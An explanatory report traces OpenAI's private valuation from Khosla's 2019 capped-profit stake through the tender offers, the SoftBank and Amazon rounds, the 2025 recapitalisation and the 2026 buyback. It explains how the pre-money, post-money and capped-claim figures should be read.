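# OpenAI's private valuation across funding rounds and tender offers, 2019–2026

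## What a private valuation is, and what OpenAI's first investors bought

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has never traded on a stock market, so its valuation is based on the prices investors have paid for stakes in private deals. Those prices imply a value for the whole company of about $29 billion in 2023, $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in a funding round that was still open in December 2026. One early investor recalls a 2019 valuation of $1 billion.

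### From one share to the whole company

A headline valuation is the single figure for the whole company that appears with a deal. It comes from a multiplication:

*headline valuation = price of one newly sold share × number of all shares*

The count normally includes shares that employees hold as options or awards. A few investors buy a small part of the company, and the formula values every share at the price they paid. That is safe where all shares carry the same rights. But investors in start-ups often negotiate protections that employees' shares lack, such as a right to their money back before other holders if someone buys the company. Research on private companies has found that the formula then overstates the company's value.

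The figure is a market price, not an appraisal. In a 2025 deposition, lawyers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company was worth at least $500 billion. He called that sum "the willing buyer-willing seller market price", according to the transcript excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026).

When a company sells new shares, the buyers' cash adds to its value. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value before that cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the cash. OpenAI's round of early 2026 started from a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The first $110 billion raised brought the post-money valuation to $840 billion, and the final total of $122 billion brought it to $852 billion, the figure in Blockport's *Nadella*. Once all the money is in, the new investors own 122/852 of the company, or about 14.3%.

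Suppose OpenAI had one billion shares before the round. A pre-money valuation of $730 billion would then mean $730 a share, and investors who put in $122 billion would get about 167 million new shares. The company would then have about 1.167 billion shares, worth $852 billion in total at the same price. Someone who owned 10% of the company before the round would own about 8.6% after it, but the holding would still be worth $73 billion.

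The valuation therefore rose from $840 billion to $852 billion without any change in opinion about OpenAI. More investors bought shares at the same price, which added $12 billion to the company's cash. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, put OpenAI's estimated value in late February 2026 at between $730 and $840 "million" (a slip for billion), as if the pre-money and post-money valuations of one deal were a low and a high estimate. A share's price rose between rounds if the next pre-money valuation was higher than the last post-money valuation.

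### Primary rounds, tender offers and buybacks

In a primary round, the company sells new shares. Its executives negotiate a pre-money valuation with one or a few large investors, then divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price per share. Other investors can then buy at that price if the company lets them. The money goes to the company, so existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of a company with more cash.

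In a tender offer, holders sell existing shares. The company usually agrees a price with outside buyers, often starting from the price in the last primary round. It decides which employees and other holders may sell, typically those who have held their shares for a minimum time, and how much each may offer. Holders have a few weeks to accept the price or keep their shares, and they do not bid against each other. If they offer more shares than the buyers want, the organiser scales the orders back. The buyers' money goes to the sellers. Since the company's cash and the number of shares stay the same, a tender offer has no separate pre-money and post-money valuation.

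The company can also choose who gets to buy. Messages from October 2022 that Heath reproduces show Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planning to ask Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would join a tender on condition of "not investing in AGI/big model competitors". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. A price agreed among invited buyers who accept such a condition is real, but it comes from a narrower market than a stock exchange.

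In a buyback, the company buys its own shares. Its board sets the price and terms, eligible holders decide whether to sell, and the cash leaves the company. If the company cancels the shares, the remaining holders each own a slightly larger fraction of a company with less money. For example, buying back $10 billion of stock at an $852 billion valuation would leave a valuation of $842 billion at the same share price. No new investor has to invest at the buyback price, so it is weaker evidence of value than the price in a primary round, unless the company uses the price from a recent primary round.

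### How far to trust a reported figure

Securities filings are the strongest evidence because companies are legally liable for material misstatements in them. Few filings cover OpenAI, however, because an unlisted company does not have to publish regular accounts. Those that do come mainly from listed investors such as Microsoft and describe the investors' own holdings.

OpenAI's own announcements come next. They are usually reliable on the amount raised, but the company decides which terms to publish, and the terms it leaves out can matter more than the amount.

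Court exhibits often fill those gaps. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the case forced the release of term sheets, emails and investment agreements. These documents were written for private use at the time of the deals, which makes them good evidence of the terms. The judge's order of January 2026, available as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, sets out a factual record that neither side disputes except where the judge notes otherwise. Filings by Musk's lawyers quote from the same material but are written to win the case, so they deserve more caution, particularly where they summarise a document rather than quote it.

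Later recollections of people who took part rank below these, followed by press reports from unnamed sources. The $1.25 trillion figure first appeared in such press reports. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) relied on a source it did not name, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gave the same numbers within a day. Two such reports are stronger evidence than one only if they had different sources. Unnamed sources are often right about large deals, but they tend to give the amount and the valuation without the terms. It may not even be clear whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. The difference is under 1% for $11 billion of new money at $1.25 trillion, but it was almost 17% for $122 billion at $730 billion.

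### The capped claims of 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit and was first funded by gifts. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the order on FindLaw. A gift buys no stake, so there is no valuation for those years. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, proposed a for-profit company that could have been valued. Musk would have held 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, according to the proposed ownership table in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk broke off the talks the same month.

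OpenAI began selling stakes through OpenAI LP, a limited partnership it announced on 11 March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the business. Investors and employees were limited partners. They signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's duty to its charter, a statement of its mission, came before their financial interests, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including those about paying out profits.

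The partners bought capped-profit units, which were claims on profits up to a maximum return. OpenAI negotiated the maximum with each partner in advance. For first-round investors it was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any profits above the maximum belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example at the time, a $10 million investment would reach its maximum after returning $1 billion.

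Investors were not promised profits below the limit either. A term sheet that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, one of the exhibits listed by The Verge, advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It reserved OpenAI's right to put all of its cash flow back into research and owe the partners nothing. But Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, read the document and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

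Under these terms, the price of a stake does not directly imply a value for the company. With ordinary shares, paying $50 million for 5% implies that the company is worth $1 billion. If an investor instead pays $50 million for 5% of the profits, with a limit of 100 times the investment, the payout is 5% of all profits distributed or $5 billion, whichever is smaller, ignoring interest and later dilution. The limit takes effect once total distributed profits pass $100 billion.

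Suppose the investor sees a 1-in-100 chance that OpenAI will one day distribute $100 billion, and otherwise expects nothing. The claim is worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and the company is worth 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Dividing the $50 million price by the investor's 5% share gives the correct company value. If the possible distribution is $1 trillion instead, at the same odds, the company is worth $10 billion, but the claim still pays at most $5 billion and is still worth $50 million. The same price for the same percentage is therefore consistent with a company worth either $1 billion or $10 billion, because the company's value includes the nonprofit's right to the excess, which nobody bought or priced.

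Paying the partners first has the opposite effect. A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf put the partnership's total limit "north of $250 billion", and according to the order, the partners had to reach that limit before the nonprofit shared in the remainder. If profits were modest, the partners would take most or all of them. A capped unit would then be worth more than an ordinary share in a company where the nonprofit takes its portion from the first dollar, and dividing price by percentage would overstate the value of the whole company.

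How much the limits mattered in 2019 depends on how likely investors thought they were to reach them. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that view, most of the company's possible value lay above the limits, in the part that had no price. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in an internal email, which Musk's lawyers quoted and Heath reprinted, that the limit was "larger than 90% of public companies" and not "terribly constraining". An investor who thinks the limit is out of reach will pay almost as much for a capped unit as for an uncapped one. Both views can be right, because a limit that almost never applies still removes a great deal of value if the rare outcomes are large enough.

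### What the first investors paid

OpenAI's March 2019 announcement named two investors, Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but gave no amounts or valuation. The only public entry price comes from Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures. He said on stage in late 2023 that the firm had invested $50 million in 2019 and that the deal was "almost impossible to diligence" because of OpenAI's unusual governance (Fortune, 2023). According to a later account in Lazarus, the firm invested at a $1 billion valuation and received 5% of the company. The investment was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and he sent the firm's backers a letter of apology for how foolhardy it looked.

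Fortune (2026) repeated these terms in April, but Khosla is the source each time, so this doesn't confirm them. The terms are plausible, and an investor is unlikely to misremember a cheque of that size, but the $1 billion valuation is less certain. The $50 million bought exactly 5% if the valuation was post-money, or about 4.8% if it was pre-money. Lazarus describes the investment as going into a nonprofit, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. The stake must have been in OpenAI LP, and if the announced cap on first-round returns applied, it could return at most $5 billion. The $1 billion is thus best read as the figure Khosla and OpenAI used to set the size of a capped claim. It has little support as a value for the whole of OpenAI, including the nonprofit's right to returns above the cap.

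Hoffman's part in the round is another reason to treat the price with caution. An April 2018 email among The Verge's exhibits predicted that the money would be "largely" Hoffman's, and he sat on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI announced the partnership. Altman later wrote that Hoffman had stepped in when no one else would. By that account, Hoffman was rescuing an organisation he helped to govern, and there may have been little bargaining over the price.

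Microsoft followed with $1 billion on 22 July 2019. The announcement (OpenAI, 2019) gave neither a valuation nor a limit on returns. The limit became public through the lawsuit. Microsoft had received a convertible limited partnership interest, which it could later exchange for another kind of stake. The interest entitled it to profits of up to $20 billion, or 20 times its investment, a fifth of the multiple OpenAI had announced for first-round investors four months earlier. According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI left the multiple out of the announcement at Microsoft's request.

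Microsoft's $1 billion bought commercial rights as well as a share of profits. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier, so part of what OpenAI spent on computing would return to it. It also obtained an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models. Nobody has published how the price divides between the profit share and these rights. A valuation would also require the percentage of profits due to Microsoft, which is in neither the announcement nor the court's order.

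The total limit on returns in 2019 is uncertain too. Musk's lawyers cite a November 2018 message in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that returns under the new structure would be capped at $500 billion and the rest would go to the nonprofit. The message concerns OpenAI's returns as a whole, though Heath's heading applies the figure to Microsoft's own $1 billion. The $500 billion limit is up to twice the total in the testimony, and the terms may have changed between the pitch and the final agreement.

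The Verge's summaries of the trial exhibits, which run to 1 May 2026, contain no entry price for the first round. The size of that round, the percentages its other investors received and the terms on which Microsoft could convert its interest remain unknown. Khosla's $1 billion is the only 2019 valuation attributed to a named participant.

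## Prices of capped and conditional stakes, 2021 to 2025

From 2021 to early 2024, every published valuation of OpenAI came from tender offers in which venture capital firms bought capped-profit units. In October 2024 the company began selling new stakes at much higher prices, on the condition that it abolish the caps, which it did a year later. OpenAI announced the valuations of the two primary rounds in this period, and the press reported the rest.

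| Date | Deal | Amount | Headline valuation | Who stated the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tender offer | Not disclosed | $14 billion or nearly $20 billion | Press |
| January 2023 | Microsoft investment | About $10 billion | None | – |
| Early 2023 | Tender offer | $300 million to $495 million | $27–29 billion | Press |
| Early 2024 | Tender offer led by Thrive | Not disclosed | $80–86 billion | Press |
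| October 2024 | Primary round led by Thrive | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | Tender offer to SoftBank | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Press |
| March 2025 | Primary round led by SoftBank | $40 billion promised, $41 billion paid | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| Mid-2025 | SoftBank purchase from employees | $1 billion | $300 billion | Press |
| October 2025 | Tender offer | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Press, later implied by OpenAI |

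### The disputed price of 2021

Reports disagree about OpenAI's valuation in the 2021 sale. The Information wrote in 2022 that existing shareholders had sold stock the year before to Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global Management, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Several people with knowledge of the deal told The Information that the price implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that a 2021 tender offer had valued the company at $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer that could value it* (2023). OpenAI declined to comment on the Journal's report when PYMNTS asked.

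Two separate sales in one year or different ways of counting the units could explain the gap, but neither report settles it. The calculated growth rate depends on which starting valuation is used. A rise to $29 billion in early 2023 is a doubling from $14 billion but only a 45% increase from $20 billion.

Microsoft also agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. The companies kept the deal quiet until January 2023. No valuation for the deal is public.

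### Microsoft's 2023 terms

On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. It did not disclose the amount or a valuation, but confirmed that it remained a capped-profit company. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from the press. Two weeks earlier, Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, had reported a plan for "up to" that sum but could not establish how much would be cash. According to TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*, Semafor later reported that much of it was cloud computing. Microsoft was therefore paying partly in cloud services, which cost it less to supply than customers pay for them.

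Semafor also described how profits would be split, and Mathews and Kahn repeated its account. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.

The limit on Microsoft's return became public at the Musk trial in May 2026. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives the same figure from Microsoft's planning documents.

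The limit was also due to rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received the money. At that rate $92 billion doubles in under four years and passes $500 billion in ten. An investor who expects large profits only in the 2030s loses much less to a limit that grows this fast than to a fixed one, but the nonprofit is left with less. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the combined limits of all holders at $275 billion, of which the nonprofit's portion was $6.08 billion.

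These terms don't give a headline valuation. Dividing $10 billion by 49% gives about $20 billion, but leaves out the 75% phase, the limit, Microsoft's earlier investments and the part it provided as computing.

### The $29 billion tender offer

The $29 billion valuation comes from a separate deal. In early January 2023, the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Thrive Capital were in talks to buy units from existing holders at a valuation of up to that amount. Mathews and Kahn verified the figure independently of the Journal.

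TechCrunch reported the outcome in April from documents it had seen. Lifeboat Foundation's repost of that article, *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation*, lists Tiger Global, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and K2 Global as buyers of just over $300 million in shares. A source also named Founders Fund. Reuters at first confused the sale with Microsoft's investment and later corrected the amount from $10 billion or more to $300 million, according to the notice on Babu's *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*. The corrected headline still calls the sale a funding round, although OpenAI received none of the money.

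A month later, Business Insider raised the reported total to $495 million but did not change the valuation (Mohamed, 2023, *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported*), so the price is better established than the amount sold. On either figure, the buyers acquired less than 2% of the company.

### Altman's dismissal and the $86 billion sale

Thrive arranged the next tender offer in late 2023. Clark reported in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares at $80 Billion-Plus* that a person with direct knowledge put the valuation at $80 billion or more. Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and employees prepared to leave in large numbers.

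If OpenAI's employees had left, buyers would have held claims on the profits of a company that had lost most of its researchers. Microsoft set up a subsidiary over the weekend to hire them and estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion, as Microsoft's Satya Nadella confirmed in a deposition that GeekWire read. The estimate gives a sense of how much of the $80 billion valuation could have been lost with them, though it isn't a valuation of OpenAI.

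OpenAI announced Altman's return on 21 November. By 29 November, sources said the tender was on track, according to a headline listed by TenderOffer.co. The deal went through in February 2024. Fox Business' *OpenAI valued at $80B after deal* cites the New York Times' valuation of $80 billion, while Trusted Insight (2024) cites Bloomberg's figure of $86 billion. OpenAI confirmed neither figure. The price held, but the buyers had largely settled it before the crisis, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of OpenAI afterwards.

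### A round with a way out

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a primary round led by Thrive. The company announced the amount and a post-money valuation of $157 billion, which implies $150.4 billion before the new money.

The announcement left out the main condition. Press reports at the time, citing unnamed sources, said investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In some accounts the investment would become debt instead. Either way, the investors were buying a stake in an OpenAI without caps, with some protection if that company never came into being. Buyers can pay more when they have such protection, so the $157 billion is a poor measure of what OpenAI was worth under its existing structure.

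SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, reportedly put $500 million into the round. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that SoftBank then offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of employees' stock at $210 a share, in line with the October valuation of $157 billion. Dividing that valuation by the share price gives about 748 million shares. Roughly 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each, provided they had received their stock more than two years earlier. They had until 24 December to decide. Later reports, including one from Barchart, put the sale at $1.5 billion.

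If the employees' stock lacked the refund right that came with the October round, SoftBank paid the same price for a weaker claim. That would suggest it expected the restructuring to succeed, or wanted a larger stake than the round had allowed.

These amounts roughly match SoftBank's own figure. In March 2025 it said it had invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI since September 2024, of which the round and the tender offer account for $2 billion. The Information reported a further purchase of about $240 million from a small group of current and former employees, which would cover the remaining $200 million if it took place in the same period.

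Sales by current and former employees since 2021 totaled nearly $3 billion, according to the same article. Subtracting the $495 million from 2023 and SoftBank's two purchases leaves about $750 million for the 2021 sale and the Thrive-led sale together. If these press figures are complete, the $86 billion valuation was based on trades in less than 1% of the company.

### SoftBank's $40 billion

The March 2025 round was six times as large, and half of it was a conditional commitment. OpenAI said it would raise $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*). SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the detailed terms.

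SoftBank signed the agreement on 31 March at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. It would pay $10 billion in April. It would pay up to $30 billion more in December if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays the holders of different claims, and OpenAI's included the profit caps. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the December payment would fall to $10 billion. SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the full $40 billion to co-investors.

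The $300 billion valuation thus assumed that the restructuring would succeed. If it had failed, OpenAI would have received $20 billion, and its post-money valuation on the same terms would have been $280 billion. After the April payment alone, the valuation was $270 billion.

OpenAI could not meet the condition alone. Microsoft had held approval rights over "Major Decisions" since 2019, and one of its executives testified that these covered the recapitalisation, according to GeekWire. Half of SoftBank's money therefore depended partly on Microsoft, which was then negotiating the size of its own stake. OpenAI also spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

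For its first payment, SoftBank received rights that would convert into preferred shares once the restructuring was complete. These shares would carry a "1x liquidation preference", the right to recover the amount invested before common shareholders received anything. Employees' shares had no such preference. If OpenAI went public, SoftBank's preferred shares would become common stock and lose the preference.

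SoftBank (2025) reported to its shareholders that the first $10 billion arrived on 15 April, $7.5 billion of it from SoftBank itself. A syndicate of other investors had put in $8.3 billion by August. In late October SoftBank reportedly approved its remaining $22.5 billion, still subject to the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). SoftBank paid that amount on 26 December. Its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) lists a final total of $41 billion, including $11 billion from co-investors, and a SoftBank stake of about 11%.

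That stake shows that SoftBank's December payment bought shares at the March price. By December, employees had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, but SoftBank's agreement listed the same $260 billion pre-money valuation for both of its payments. At the March price, SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 10% of the company, and its other purchases plausibly make up the rest of the stake. If it had paid the newer price in December, its total stake would have been closer to 8% or 9%. The largest single payment OpenAI received in 2025 is therefore evidence of how SoftBank valued the company in March, not of what the company was worth in December.

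### From $300 billion to $500 billion

In the summer of 2025, SoftBank had just closed a $1 billion purchase of stock from OpenAI employees at a $300 billion valuation while it, Thrive and Dragoneer Investment Group were discussing another purchase of about $6 billion at $500 billion, according to Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. Negotiations for the $300 billion deal had started first, and employees who sold in it received about 40% less per share than those who waited for the second.

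The larger sale closed by 2 October 2025. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, around 1.3% of the company, to a group that also included the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. These details come from an unnamed source in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025), and OpenAI declined to comment. The units were still capped, but buyers had good reason to expect the caps to be removed soon, because Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a memorandum on 11 September that gave them 45 days to finalise the restructuring.

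OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, according to Barchart, so holders sold about two-thirds of what they could have. Ghaffary's source suggested the shortfall could reflect employees' confidence in the company. It might, since people who expect a higher price later have a reason to wait.

The limit on individual sales may also explain the gap. About 75 of more than 600 sellers sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*. Together they account for about $2.25 billion, a third of the sale, and some may have wanted to sell more. It is unclear whether the $10.3 billion already took the limit into account. If it did, holders chose to keep $3.7 billion of stock they could have sold. Otherwise, the limit explains at least part of the gap.

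Weak demand is the least likely cause, because OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million at investors' request and the sale was slightly larger than the $6 billion discussed in August.

### How the caps ended

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control because it can appoint and replace the corporation's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* that Altman received no stake in the exchange.

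Holders exchanged their capped claims for stock with no limit on its value. Microsoft exchanged a claim with a target of $92 billion, before the annual increases, for shares worth about $135 billion on paper. OpenAI describes all holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock". This is hard to reconcile with the preferred shares in SoftBank's March agreement, and it is unclear from this description whether SoftBank kept its liquidation preference.

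The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the limits. The value of that right depends on when the profits would have come. Suppose OpenAI had distributed $500 billion under the 2023 terms before any increase in the limits. The holders would have received $275 billion and the nonprofit the remaining $225 billion, plus its own $6 billion within the limits. That is well above the $130 billion its new stake was worth. After four years of 20% increases, however, the limits would have totalled about $570 billion, so the same distribution would have left nothing above them. The new stake also gives the Foundation its full 26% even if OpenAI turns out to be only modestly profitable, in which case the old terms would have paid it very little.

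The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Foundation's 26% stake excludes the warrant, so the figure understates what the Foundation holds and overstates the portion of the company that other shareholders would own if the price rose that much.

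OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at approximately $135 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation's 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, implies the same total. These figures don't independently confirm the valuation, because OpenAI based them on it, but they show that the company publicly used a price on which it had declined to comment four weeks earlier.

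Microsoft's percentage stake provides a better check, and by that measure the conditional stakes appear to have converted at the prices OpenAI had announced. Without the recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5%, according to the same announcement. New investors bought 4.2% of the company in October 2024 ($6.6 billion of $157 billion) and 13.3% in the SoftBank round ($40 billion of $300 billion). Reducing 32.5% by each in turn gives 27.0%, which matches Microsoft's actual stake, leaving aside any stock it bought in those rounds. The match depends on counting the full $40 billion, although SoftBank's last $22.5 billion was still two months away. Counting only the $18.3 billion that had arrived by August would leave Microsoft with about 29%.

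## Prices of ordinary stock in 2026

After the recapitalisation, OpenAI could sell stock whose value was not capped. A primary round that closed in March 2026 set a headline valuation of $852 billion. A second round, in the autumn, set a headline valuation of $1.25 trillion but still did not have enough buyers at the start of December. Between the two rounds, OpenAI filed for a stock market listing, postponed it and bought back some of its stock.

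| Date (2026) | Event | Amount | Valuation | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Primary round announced | $110 billion | $840 billion | Agreed with investors |
| 31 March | Same round closed | $122 billion committed | $852 billion | Agreed with investors |
| August | Buyback | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Set by OpenAI |
| September | Autumn round planned | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion or more | Asked |
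| Late October | Autumn round cut | Up to $30 billion, then about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Asked |
| 6 November | First close | About $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Agreed with the first investors |

### What the $122 billion consisted of

The February announcement listed investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's $110B funding round draws investment from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank*. The $730 billion pre-money valuation was 46% above the $500 billion valuation at which employees had sold stock the previous October.

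When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) put the total at "$122 billion in committed capital", much of which was due later. The additional $12 billion came from Microsoft, many investment firms and, for the first time, individuals investing through banks, who put in more than $3 billion.

| Investor | Commitment | When payment was due |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March, $35 billion when a later condition is met |
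| Nvidia | $30 billion | No date in OpenAI's announcement |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| All others | $12 billion | No date in OpenAI's announcement |

If Nvidia and the smaller investors paid in full at the close, OpenAI had received about $67 billion by 1 April and $87 billion by 1 October. The other $35 billion is Amazon's conditional commitment.

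### Amazon's $35 billion

In their joint statement, Amazon and OpenAI wrote that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". The terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a securities filing from the same day, allow nearly three years. Amazon must buy the shares once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its stock in the United States, whichever comes first. The agreement lapses if Amazon has not invested by 31 December 2028, though that date can move forward in some circumstances.

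The filing does not specify the milestones, and Amazon removed confidential passages from the agreement before publishing it. GeekWire noted that the companies were keeping some terms secret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone.

Amazon may also choose to buy some or all of the shares earlier at the March price, even if OpenAI's value has risen. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, stock that cost $35 billion at the March price would be worth about $51 billion. Amazon has little reason to hurry, since it keeps both its cash and the right to buy while it waits, so a delay in payment is not a sign that it has lost confidence in OpenAI.

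OpenAI has some protection too. If it listed at a lower price than in March, Amazon would still have to pay the March price, subject to conditions that are partly secret. The agreement fixes the price for both sides, and it's unclear which side gains more. If Amazon does, its first $15 billion bought that advantage as well as the shares, so the true price of the shares was slightly lower than the headline valuation implies. Amazon also signed agreements that day to supply OpenAI with cloud computing and to offer services based on OpenAI's models.

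Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the post-money valuation would be $817 billion instead of $852 billion, but the share price would be the same. Amazon's condition affects only the number of shares and the company's cash, so it is less of a problem for the valuation than SoftBank's was in 2025. SoftBank's condition, the end of the profit caps, affected the value of every stake.

Amazon had invested $15 billion in OpenAI and committed another $35 billion, according to its first-quarter report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). At the March price, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the $15 billion would buy about 1.8% of the company and the full $50 billion about 5.9%. Amazon gave no percentage for comparison in its February filing.

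### SoftBank's stake as a check on the price

According to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), its three payments would bring its total investment since September 2024 to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. Issuing the new shares would reduce the stake it held before the round from about 11% to about 9.4%, and $30 billion at the March price would buy another 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%.

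SoftBank therefore appears to have paid the announced price, without a large hidden discount. The check is too rough to show whether the share count includes shares reserved for Amazon. Excluding them gives 13.5%, and the error from rounding SoftBank's earlier stake to 11% is almost as large as the difference.

SoftBank made all three payments on schedule. It borrowed the first $10 billion on the day it invested, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the third with money from bonds it sold in September, and has since repaid the loans it took out for the investment, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of SoftBank's November results.

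On 1 October, SoftBank paid the price fixed in February, although OpenAI had already begun asking other investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. SoftBank's December 2025 payment was likewise at the March 2025 price.

SoftBank again bought preferred shares, and Amazon's shares are also preferred. These shares are "ordinary" in that they have no profit cap, but they may carry a liquidation preference like the one in SoftBank's 2025 agreement. SoftBank's 2026 announcement doesn't mention one. If the new shares have one, the headline valuation is too high, but only slightly as long as OpenAI seems very unlikely to be sold for less than investors put in.

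### The postponed listing

On 8 June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The filing set no share price, so it gave no new evidence of OpenAI's value. A confidential filing lets the US securities regulator review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

A listing in 2026 would have required OpenAI to publish audited accounts and let thousands of investors trade its shares at prices the company did not control. In February, FOX Business reported that the listing was expected later that year, but OpenAI then postponed it to 2027. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 1 December that the new target was the first half of 2027.

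Postponing the listing also affected the money from the March round. A US listing was the more predictable of the two triggers that would have obliged Amazon to pay its $35 billion. OpenAI then set out to raise $30 billion privately, close to the amount Amazon would have paid. No one involved has publicly connected the two sums, but the postponement helps explain why OpenAI sought more money within six months of raising $122 billion.

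### The August buyback

In August, OpenAI ran a buyback of about $7 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. That is about 0.8% of the company.

OpenAI set the price itself, and no outside investor had to agree to it, so the unchanged price doesn't show that the company's value hadn't changed in five months. Reusing the last round's price is convenient for a board, which can defend it without a new negotiation.

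A board may have reasons to set a price above or below the true value. A low price saves cash and benefits the holders who keep their shares, while a high price rewards employees and may persuade them to stay. Sales are some evidence of the value, since they show that holders would accept the price, but a seller may just want to buy a house or reduce the risk of having both salary and savings in one company.

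Later events suggest the August price was low. In September, investors were reportedly interested in buying at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, roughly 40% higher. Stock that sold for $7 billion in the buyback would have been worth about $10 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation agreed in November. Employees who sold at a $300 billion valuation in mid-2025, shortly before the sale at $500 billion, had likewise missed a gain by selling early.

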